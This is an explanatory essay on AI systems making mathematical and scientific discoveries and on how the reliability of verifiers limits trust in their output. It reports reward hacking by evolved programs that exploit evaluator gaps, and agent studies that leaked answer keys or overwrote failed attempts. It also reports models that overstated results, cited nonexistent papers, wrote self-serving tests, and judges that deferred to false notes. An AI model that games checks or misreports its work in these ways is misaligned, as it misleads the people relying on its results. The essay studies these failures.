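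Researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on it in several cases, but fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. AlphaEvolve did best when scores rose smoothly as candidates got closer to a good solution, and it sometimes did poorly when they didn't. An evaluator can be exact and still give the search little guidance, for example if nearly every candidate scores zero.

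The researchers also asked for programs that work at every size of a problem, because a high score for one object doesn't establish a general rule. One problem was to make finite field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, another DeepMind system, derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean. In other cases people did this work. AlphaEvolve's constructions for two related problems led the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, to write new papers.

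Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with a much smaller one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a simple problem, the small model needed about twice as many calls but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weak one as well. The researchers suggest that the weak model's ideas are generally worse but add variety. An exact evaluator reliably discards the bad ideas, so they do little harm.

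### What a new record is worth

An evaluator can confirm that an object beats the record, but not that the object is the best possible or that the record was hard to beat. Two low-cost projects from 2026 show how much these limits matter.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to place as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros so that no three rows and three columns have ones in all nine cells where they cross. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, a checker has to examine only 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns, but there are 2^231 ways to fill the grid.

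For three grid sizes, the best grid had as many ones as a known upper limit allows, which proves that it is optimal. The maximum for the 11-by-21 grid, for example, is 116. For 41 other sizes, the researchers found grids that fell short of the upper limit, sometimes by only one. They know of no earlier explicit values for these sizes. They also tried seven sizes with known answers and reached the optimum for only four, which suggests that some of the 41 new values can still be improved. Each size cost between $15 and $30.

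Their scoring method gives a little credit to promising failures. Each program produces two grids. The first must obey the rule and earns a point for each 1 it contains, with a bonus for equalling or beating the best grid so far. The second may break the rule, but it can earn at most half a point, so it usually matters only as a tiebreaker.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes the other project, which tried to fit N circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The system ran on a home computer and kept only one leading program. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a complete replacement, and a separate checker tested whether all the circles lay inside the square without overlapping. After 14 rounds and $27.72 in model costs, the system had broken ten records by 2.4% to 5.4% on Packomania, a website that has tracked such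 packings since 1998. The website accepted all ten new records.

However, Sander's log shows that the starting program, a conventional optimiser, had already beaten all ten records before the first call to the model. It accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement over the old records. The later programs raised the total over all 12 targets by about 1%. Nearly all of this remaining gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96, while the other nine cost $22.76.

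The old records were also weak. The best total must increase with the number of circles, because another tiny circle always fits in a gap. But the old record for 101 circles was 5.164, and the records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower. Adding tiny circles to the packing of 101 would have broken those four records. The new packings are valid and better than the old ones, but they do little to show whether language models can find what experts have tried hard to find.

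Some other constructions are harder to find. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that three researchers working with Claude announced in August 2026 that they had found such matrices for all 12 sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. The 668-row case had been the smallest unsolved one since 2005.

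### Does the search strategy matter?

An evolutionary system uses more computation than a single attempt, so it might succeed mainly because it tries many candidates rather than because of how it chooses parents. Oved, Pony and colleagues found in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that the usual tests cannot reliably rank evolutionary strategies. They compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on two mathematical and three engineering tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 programs for each strategy on each task.

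Most published comparisons use one to three runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to several places, EvoX was the worst of the three strategies with a single run but the best when the researchers kept the best of 40 runs. The best way to divide the computation also varied. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four long runs, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones.

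*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), by the same team, compares evolution with independent sampling. For the sampling, the researchers drew 8,000 programs per task from GPT-5 mini, giving it only the task description, and kept the best. Earlier studies usually allowed both methods the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. The next table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded that of sampling, across the three strategies, after the researchers removed programs that exploited the scoring.

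| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling model requests | 0% | 0% |

Evolution made a large difference only on the Heilbronn task, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that repeated edits to a good program keep improving it on this task, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. In a smaller replication with Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage again depended on the task.

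These figures probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens used in the evolutionary runs. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, but evolution was still getting better. A difference of a few per cent can also decide whether a result is a discovery. After 40 full runs on circle packing, the best and worst evolutionary strategies differed by only 0.5%, so a method 4% behind would be far from a record.

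AlphaEvolve leaves the language model unchanged and puts what it has learned into the prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to keep training the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. Losing coverage of other problems does no harm, because the model doesn't need to remain good at them, but training could still eliminate an approach to this problem before that approach succeeds.

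### When the evaluator leaves something out

A computed score is exact only for the property it measures. In the transaction scheduling task, a program has to order 300 database transactions, in three sets of 100, so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction from each set and skipped the other 297. It scored more than four times as high as any complete schedule.

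This trick appeared in only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, so a researcher who made a few runs would probably have missed it. It became the reported result because the best of many runs was kept. Evolution also spread the trick, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. OpenEvolve's best program was harder to recognise as a cheat because it completed two sets and dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

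When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling with the same number of tokens fell from 406% to 2%. The Cloudcast evaluator was also flawed because it calculated a plan's cost from network data that the plan supplied, so a program could report cheap connections that did not exist. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the plan's network with the real one.

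This is the same reward hacking that occurs with reward models, but a programmer can often fix an exact evaluator completely. One extra line of code that counts the scheduled transactions would have closed the first gap. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the whole object and did not have this problem. Sander's checker also shared no code with the programs it tested and recalculated the total from the circles themselves.

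### Searching for formal proofs

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof about infinitely many cases rather than constructing an object that a program can score. Epoch AI, a research group, chose Lean proofs as the format for a set of open problems because they cover far more of mathematics than constructions do. For each problem, a model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

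In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues (2026) ran the first large test of this approach on open problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that two of the solved Erdős problems had been open for 56 years and that the system also settled a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry.

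The success rates were 2.5% for the Erdős problems and 8.9% for the OEIS conjectures. The OEIS rate describes a selected set, not open conjectures in general. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the team started with 2,649 conjectures and had Google's Gemini choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean, and the team dropped eight for technical reasons.

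The exact checker was indispensable because so few attempts succeeded. If the system had instead given one proof per Erdős problem to a fallible judge that accepts 5% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones, the judge would have accepted about eight correct proofs and 17 wrong ones. Mathematicians would then have had to tell them apart. Lean rejects wrong proofs, so failed attempts cost only money. The researchers report spending a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem, the total cost, including failures, would be about $12,000 for each of the nine solutions.

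The researchers also tested a basic version, in which a general-purpose language model writes a proof, Lean reports the errors and the model tries again. According to 张 (2026), in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, the full version adds an evolutionary algorithm that coordinates several agents, and it can call AlphaProof as a specialist. The basic version solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The additions therefore reduced the cost but weren't needed to solve these nine, which is similar to what Oved and colleagues found on most of their tasks.

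Models on a tight budget still fail to resolve most open problems. Epoch AI gave several models 68 open Erdős problems with $300 for each. The best model resolved two (3%), and the others resolved none.

Failed attempts also had some value. The unfinished proofs were in Lean, so mathematicians working with DeepMind's team could trust the completed parts and concentrate on the gaps. When a fallible judge assesses a partial proof written in ordinary language, someone has to recheck the completed parts.

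### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but no number of examples could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The generator here was a mathematician working with a model, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues studied autonomous agents.

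As Liu reports, Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, instead of a conventional paper. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Lean checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted five days after the first.

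The proof was therefore known to be correct before most mathematicians had understood it. Referees usually become convinced of a conventional proof by following its ideas. Lean doesn't test for length or clarity, so it accepted the 17 million lines as readily as a version less than a hundredth as long. People had to check only the theorem's statement, which takes a few lines and uses standard definitions. This makes an exact checker especially useful for unfamiliar ideas, because it checks a strange method in the same way as a common one.

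### Can generative AI make discoveries?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2026 talk that ordinary generative AI can't do real science. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he reasoned that a model trained on examples learns to produce outputs that resemble them, so the credit for a good output usually belongs to the examples. A truly new output goes beyond the examples, and in his view the model can't tell whether it is any good.

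Sutton thinks discovery takes three steps: varying ideas, evaluating them and keeping what works. Generative models vary their outputs, but without evaluation a new idea "flickers away and is lost". The evaluation can come from a person, a formal proof or a program that runs successfully. Sutton therefore counts AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery".

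AlphaEvolve matches this description almost exactly. The language model varies the programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best stay in the population. Its successes, and those of AlphaProof Nexus, are therefore consistent with Sutton's argument. They support the claim that evaluation is needed, since nearly all the candidates in these searches failed and someone or something had to pick out the ones that worked.

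The results fit less well with the idea that a model's outputs are either imitations or random novelties. If new programs were good only by luck, a search would need enormous numbers of them. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples, but AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from stronger models. In the comparison by Oved and colleagues, GPT-5 mini wrote independent programs without feedback, and the best of them came within about 5% of evolutionary search on four of five tasks. The useful programs were already among the model's outputs, and the evaluator only had to pick them out. But many of these programs may have recombined known methods, so this is weaker evidence about novelty than about quality.

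Sutton's claim is also hard to test on the strongest models of 2026, because developers train them with reinforcement learning as well as on examples. Liu describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. The proof was new and correct before any of them evaluated it, which would refute the claim if the model had learned only by imitation. But a defender of Sutton can reply that the model learned to evaluate its own reasoning during training.

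A fair test would take a model trained only on examples and use an exact checker to search its outputs for solutions to open problems. Yue and colleagues found that base models solve more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions given enough attempts, which suggests that such a search could succeed. But those problems had known answers, and similar ones may have been in the training data.

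### The wrong statement and the old result

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, which became an issue with Erdős problem 728. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Here a! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Read literally, the problem has a trivial answer. If a equals n, both products are n!·b!, so the first always divides the second, and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős must have meant to exclude such cases, but the problem's text did not specify how.

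*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how AI systems produced two Lean proofs, each for a different reading of the problem. Kevin Barreto announced the first on January 4, 2026. Harmonic's Aristotle system had produced it from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in an online forum agreed that it answered only one reading of the problem, called it a partial result, and settled on the reading they thought Erdős had intended. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and Aristotle produced the second proof on January 6.

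The second proof shows that infinitely many solutions have a gap roughly proportional to the logarithm of n, even when a and b must both stay clearly below n. Both proofs were valid and Lean accepted them, but the forum's discussion determined which one counted as a solution. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully resolved by AI without human help, although people had first worked out the intended meaning of the problem.

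Translation into Lean can add errors even when the original wording is clear. For example, a formal statement might accidentally include the case n = 0, which makes a plausible conjecture false for an uninteresting reason. *OEIS Open* describes this risk as fairly low for conjectures about integer sequences, because they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. Other areas need long chains of definitions, any of which can be wrong. *h1* (2026) reports eight Lean proofs of open conjectures, but two of the formal statements had to be corrected first. DeepMind's mathematicians noticed that provers can help find such mistakes, because a suspiciously easy proof often points to a faulty statement.

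In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports that other researchers disputed whether the formal statement faithfully expresses the informal claim.

A valid proof of the right statement may still be old. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle also produced a proof of Erdős problem 397. The problem turned out to be from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was correct, but students had already solved the problem, which Lean cannot detect. The proof may not have been new to the model either, since a solution may have been in its training data.

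The theorem proved for problem 728 seems to be new, though the method was partly familiar. A forum participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched the literature and found none, but such a search can miss a solution that uses different terms or appears in an obscure journal. The proof's strategy resembles one that the mathematician Carl Pomerance published in 2015. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he quickly obtained a similar result by extending his own method.

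Credit can be even harder to settle. In August 2026, OpenAI published its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. According to Liu, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. Checking this would require knowing what Astra was trained on, which a Lean certificate does not record.

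## How reliable are new ideas when only a fallible judge can check them?

Most research is never checked with a proof assistant. Mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, and no formal rule can decide what an experiment means. An AI system that works on such material needs a fallible judge, so the trustworthiness of its output depends on the judge's errors. In a large test on open mathematical problems, about one in 15 of the solutions that such a judge accepted was correct and answered the intended question.

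### Aletheia

Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, works entirely in ordinary language. It consists of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call the same Gemini model. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the generator writes a candidate solution and the verifier checks it for flaws. In Google DeepMind's flowchart (2026), a solution that needs only minor fixes goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier. If the flaw is serious, the generator tries again. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution. If the attempts reach a preset limit first, Aletheia stops and reports that it has failed.

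Lu and colleagues found that a model usually gains little from checking its own work. But Feng and colleagues noticed that a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a solution if they separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it and gave the model suitable instructions. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training encourages guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

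The next table shows how often Aletheia returned a solution and how often mathematicians judged the returned solutions correct.

| Test | Solutions returned | Correct among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| Exercises at doctoral level | fewer than 60% | more than 82% |
| First Proof (research questions), two runs | 6 of 10 in each | 4 of 6 and 5 of 6 |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% |

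Verifier precision falls sharply on the open problems, as the base-rate calculation predicts for tasks the generator can rarely solve. The Erdős run also used a model from November 2025 that was substantially weaker than the later ones, which explains part of the drop.

Some errors are hard for any verifier to catch if it reads only the solution. Without internet access, the model sometimes cited papers that did not exist. After it was trained to use search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for theorems they did not contain. In one solution, it credited a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't include that result.

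### From 700 open problems to four new results

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open on a website devoted to Erdős's conjectures. Their paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), reports what was left after each round of checking.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the verifier accepted | 212 |
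| Solutions that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5, later 4 |

The team could not have read solutions to all 700 problems, but the verifier left only 212 to read. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. However, the researchers did not grade the attempts that the verifier rejected, so nobody knows how many of them contained good ideas.

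The verifier's false acceptances are easier to count. Excluding 12 solutions that were too ambiguous to grade, Aletheia returned no correct solution for 625 problems, and for 137 of these (22%) it returned a wrong one. The 22% is a share of problems, not of wrong candidates. Aletheia could attempt each problem several times, and each attempt was another chance for the verifier to accept an error.

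Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of those questions were trivial. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. The website explains its conventions, but the researchers had not given Aletheia these explanations, so it often chose a different valid meaning. Feng and colleagues also observed that the model tends to choose the easiest reading of an ambiguous question to answer, even when an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. They compare this to reward hacking. A verifier that misreads the question in the same way will approve the solution.

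Aletheia solved a nontrivial version of Problem 75 that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the formulation in the paper was itself flawed. The team learned this only after consulting outside experts.

The slowest step was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problems. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to five by the time of the first report, then to four when the researchers reclassified problem 935 as an independent rediscovery. Liu still gives four in November 2026. For five of the 13 meaningful solutions, Aletheia had found that the answer was already in print. Another problem, number 1089, had been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved one of Erdős's problems. The researchers also worry about "subconscious plagiarism",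 in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

A Lean proof would have ruled out the 137 flawed solutions but not the other two issues. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checked proof can still fail to address the intended problem or add nothing new.

The new results were also modest. The experts thought none was worth a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of graduate exercises. The solution to problem 1051 was the most interesting, and mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think generalised it into a paper. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

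Aletheia did better on a question from arithmetic geometry. A group of mathematicians had calculated some examples of quantities called eigenweights but had no general formula. Aletheia derived one without human help, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the group. Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and a similar amount of computation but lacked Aletheia's loop, failed on all three prompts involved. A fallible verifier can therefore be part of a system that finds something new and worth publishing. Such successes were rare, though, and the wider testing effort that produced this one made no progress on most research problems.

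### First Proof

First Proof avoids two of the difficulties with the Erdős problems, because the mathematicians who wrote its questions knew what they meant to ask and already had the answers. In February 2026, they published ten questions from their own research, and they released their solutions about a week later. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged six of the ten to be solved by Aletheia. The experts disagreed on Problem 8, where five of seven called the solution correct.

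The figure of six combines two runs with different versions of Gemini and counts the better solution to each problem. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. In one run, the solution to Problem 7 had a critical flaw and the one to Problem 8 was inadequate. In the other, Aletheia's solution to Problem 5 was based on a misinterpretation of the problem. Someone with only one run and no expert to check it would have had six approved solutions without being able to tell which one or two were wrong.

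People who announce results are fallible judges too. OpenAI called its own solutions to six of the problems "highly likely" to be correct, but others soon found a flaw in one of them.

A natural-language verifier can also serve as a first filter before an exact one. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes and checks a proof in ordinary language and a second translates it into Lean for formal verification. The system settled a 2014 question in commutative algebra. During the translation, the second agent had to fill gaps in the proof that the first had approved.

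### What agents catch when they run the code

Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is often the experiment's own code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Human operators chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or examined language models with no more than 14 billion parameters, so other agents could rerun them.

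The agents were good at checking numbers. When they recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 announced corrections to their own claims before publishing the relevant study.

One laboratory founded a journal with AI agents as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. While reviewing was interrupted, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission and found leaked answers. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant,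 and the agent withdrew the study.

Referees who read only the text did much worse. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which acknowledged the limitation. If half of all drafts are faulty, such an objection raises the chance that a draft is faulty from 50% to only 52%.

Even so, the referees' criticisms were useful as suggestions of possible errors to test. A guest editor used code as the verifier, turning 276 of the criticisms into scripts and running them on the original data. These tests overturned a study's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

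Running the code does not help interpret a result. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. Agents once plotted thousands of errors caused by usage limits and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

The agents produced few new ideas. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones) with 166 papers accepted by major conferences.

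| Share of papers | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison favours people, because conferences reject most papers that offer nothing new, while the agents' server had no such filter. The agents' community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. But a difference of 70 percentage points is probably too large for selection alone to explain. Most of the agents' studies went no further than diagnosing a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves.

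In a second comparison, of 202 pairs of agent and human papers, the human papers scored only 0.39 points out of ten higher for novelty, while the agent papers scored two points higher for rigour. The judges were two Gemini models that read only the text, so these ratings deserve less weight than the counts. Judging may also narrow research. In the experiment's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

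Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, are more optimistic. They gave groups of coding agents a field or topic and access to the literature, and told them to make useful progress. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They had not established how much of the work was new. As in the Erdős study, the hard part became judging results rather than producing them.

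### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

A research proposal is harder to judge than a finished study because there are no results to recompute. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Even the 60% may partly reflect luck, because it was the best score among the models tested and random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026 and found no improvement. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

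*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes another test, SoundnessBench, which contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the original reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals, and a first filter with this bias lets through too many weak ideas.

A model judge that accepts too much overall can still mark down a good proposal because it is unfamiliar. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which model judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. If the same happens with proposals, it would hurt careful writers with untried ideas, who have good reason to be uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject more correct answers on hard problems, which also suggests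 that judges may undervalue good but unusual ideas.

The evidence about human judges is just as indirect. The judges in the experiment by Hu and colleagues tended to rate novel ideas as less useful, which could mean that unusual ideas are less useful or that people underrate them. But the judges did not always penalise novelty, because they rated the models' more novel ideas about as useful as people's. A direct test would compare the ratings of familiar and unusual ideas that someone had already tried and that had worked equally well.

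Better judgement would not help if the generator never produced a good idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models could measure how well each attempt worked, so they mainly lacked good ideas. But both also overstated their results in their write-ups, and a reader who had only those would have thought the methods better than they were.

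### When agents write their own tests

Tests run by a computer seem safer than a written opinion, but they lose this advantage if the agent being tested can rewrite them. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers then measured how well the final programs played under slightly different conditions that the models had never seen.

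All 35 programs, one for each combination of model and game, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. Yet 15 of them played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's programs for all five games got perfect scores on its own tests, but its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored zero.

This can happen without cheating. A model that misinterprets the game may build the same mistake into both its program and its test. Some models also found a good strategy and later removed it without a drop in their own scores. Stricter rules for the tests didn't solve the problem. On Breakout, four of six models did worse when they could change tests only to make them stronger than when they had no rule. The same was true when every new program had to beat a trivial one.

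Guo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any rule based only on what the agent can see. Suppose the rule decides whether to accept a change to the program. Let m be its chance of rejecting a harmless change, and f its chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

m + f ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV is the largest difference in probability, over everything the agent might observe, between harmless and harmful changes. If no observation is more than 20 percentage points likelier in one case than in the other, m and f add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. Only evidence that separates the two cases better can reduce both errors.

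The researchers address this with a hidden test that compares each new program with the current one. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the change. If performance clearly drops, the system restores the old program and tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average Breakout score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference of 30.5. When the agents could also see their scores on the hidden test, results were worse for five of six models and the same for the sixth.

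It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the outside evidence. In a smaller comparison, four models each proposed the same number of changes. The average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden test. It was 13.9 when the system relied on the agent's own tests but restored the old version after every rejection, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from keeping good programs. The hidden test was also fallible. In one run, a change passed the hidden test and raised the score there from 12.7 to 14.2, while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

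### When a judge knows what someone else thinks

Judges with tools can be wrong even after finding the right evidence. Brown and colleagues studied four language models that judged whether an agent had completed a task. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work, run code and inspect files. Before some judgements, the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

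The note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, and 40% of them in the worst case. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all the rows had arrived and passed the work, but when the note was added, it failed the work despite again confirming that all the rows were there.

In 67% and 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the supposed expert. Telling such a judge to investigate longer may not help, since both Claude models changed their verdicts slightly more often after longer investigations. The two open-weight models did so less often.

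On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes that the work had failed did more damage than false notes that it had succeeded. If early reviewers tend to dismiss unusual work, each later judge who sees their verdict becomes more likely to dismiss it too. A second opinion is also less valuable when the second judge has read the first verdict, because the two judges' errors are no longer independent.

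A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced how often notes from earlier reviews led the judge to correct an initially wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. About a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, while in the rest the judge mostly just followed a note that happened to be right. Developers could avoid this trade-off by recording the judge's own verdict before showing it the notes, though Brown and colleagues did not test that order.

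### Is self-improvement stronger where verification is more exact?

After reviewing 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs, Chen and colleagues concluded that the strength of the improvement follows the reliability of the verifier. They rank verifiers in four levels:

1. formal verifiers, such as proof checkers
2. feedback from running code, such as tests and benchmarks
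3. learned judges, such as reward models and language models
4. a model's own confidence or consistency

The most impressive discoveries, such as those of AlphaEvolve, come from the top two levels. The evidence cited for the bottom level is an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the models mostly rephrased what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

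Chen and colleagues call the relationship a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". One reason for caution is that improvement is easier to demonstrate where verification is exact. Proofs can show that a system has become better at mathematics, but there is no comparable way to show an equal improvement in choosing research topics. Developers have also put far more effort into mathematics and code than into most other subjects. A fairer test would train the same model on the same task several times, changing only how exact the verifier is.

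The ranking has exceptions in both directions. Motwani and colleagues' model improved its fiction with its own judgements as the only reward, and human readers preferred the results. The Atari agents had second-level feedback, from running code, but it was nearly worthless because they had written the tests themselves. The ranking therefore works only if something outside the system's control determines what the verifier checks.

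An exact evaluator also does not check whether the goal is worth pursuing. A system that uses one can keep getting better at a task that has stopped being worth doing, and its scores would not show this.

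## When should checking limit generation, and when should it yield?

Checking should limit generation when a wrong output could do harm before anyone catches it, and yield when a reliable test comes later and one rare find is worth many failed tests. For cases in between, a developer can estimate how strict the verifier should be and design the rest of the system around that level of strictness.

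### Deciding factors

Five factors matter most:

- the cost of accepting a wrong candidate
- the value of a rare find
- the price of a check
- how often the verifier is wrong about unusual candidates
- whether a later check exists

Suppose that acting on a correct candidate gains V, acting on a wrong one loses L, and the candidate is correct with probability q. Acting on it is worthwhile on average if

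q > L / (V + L).

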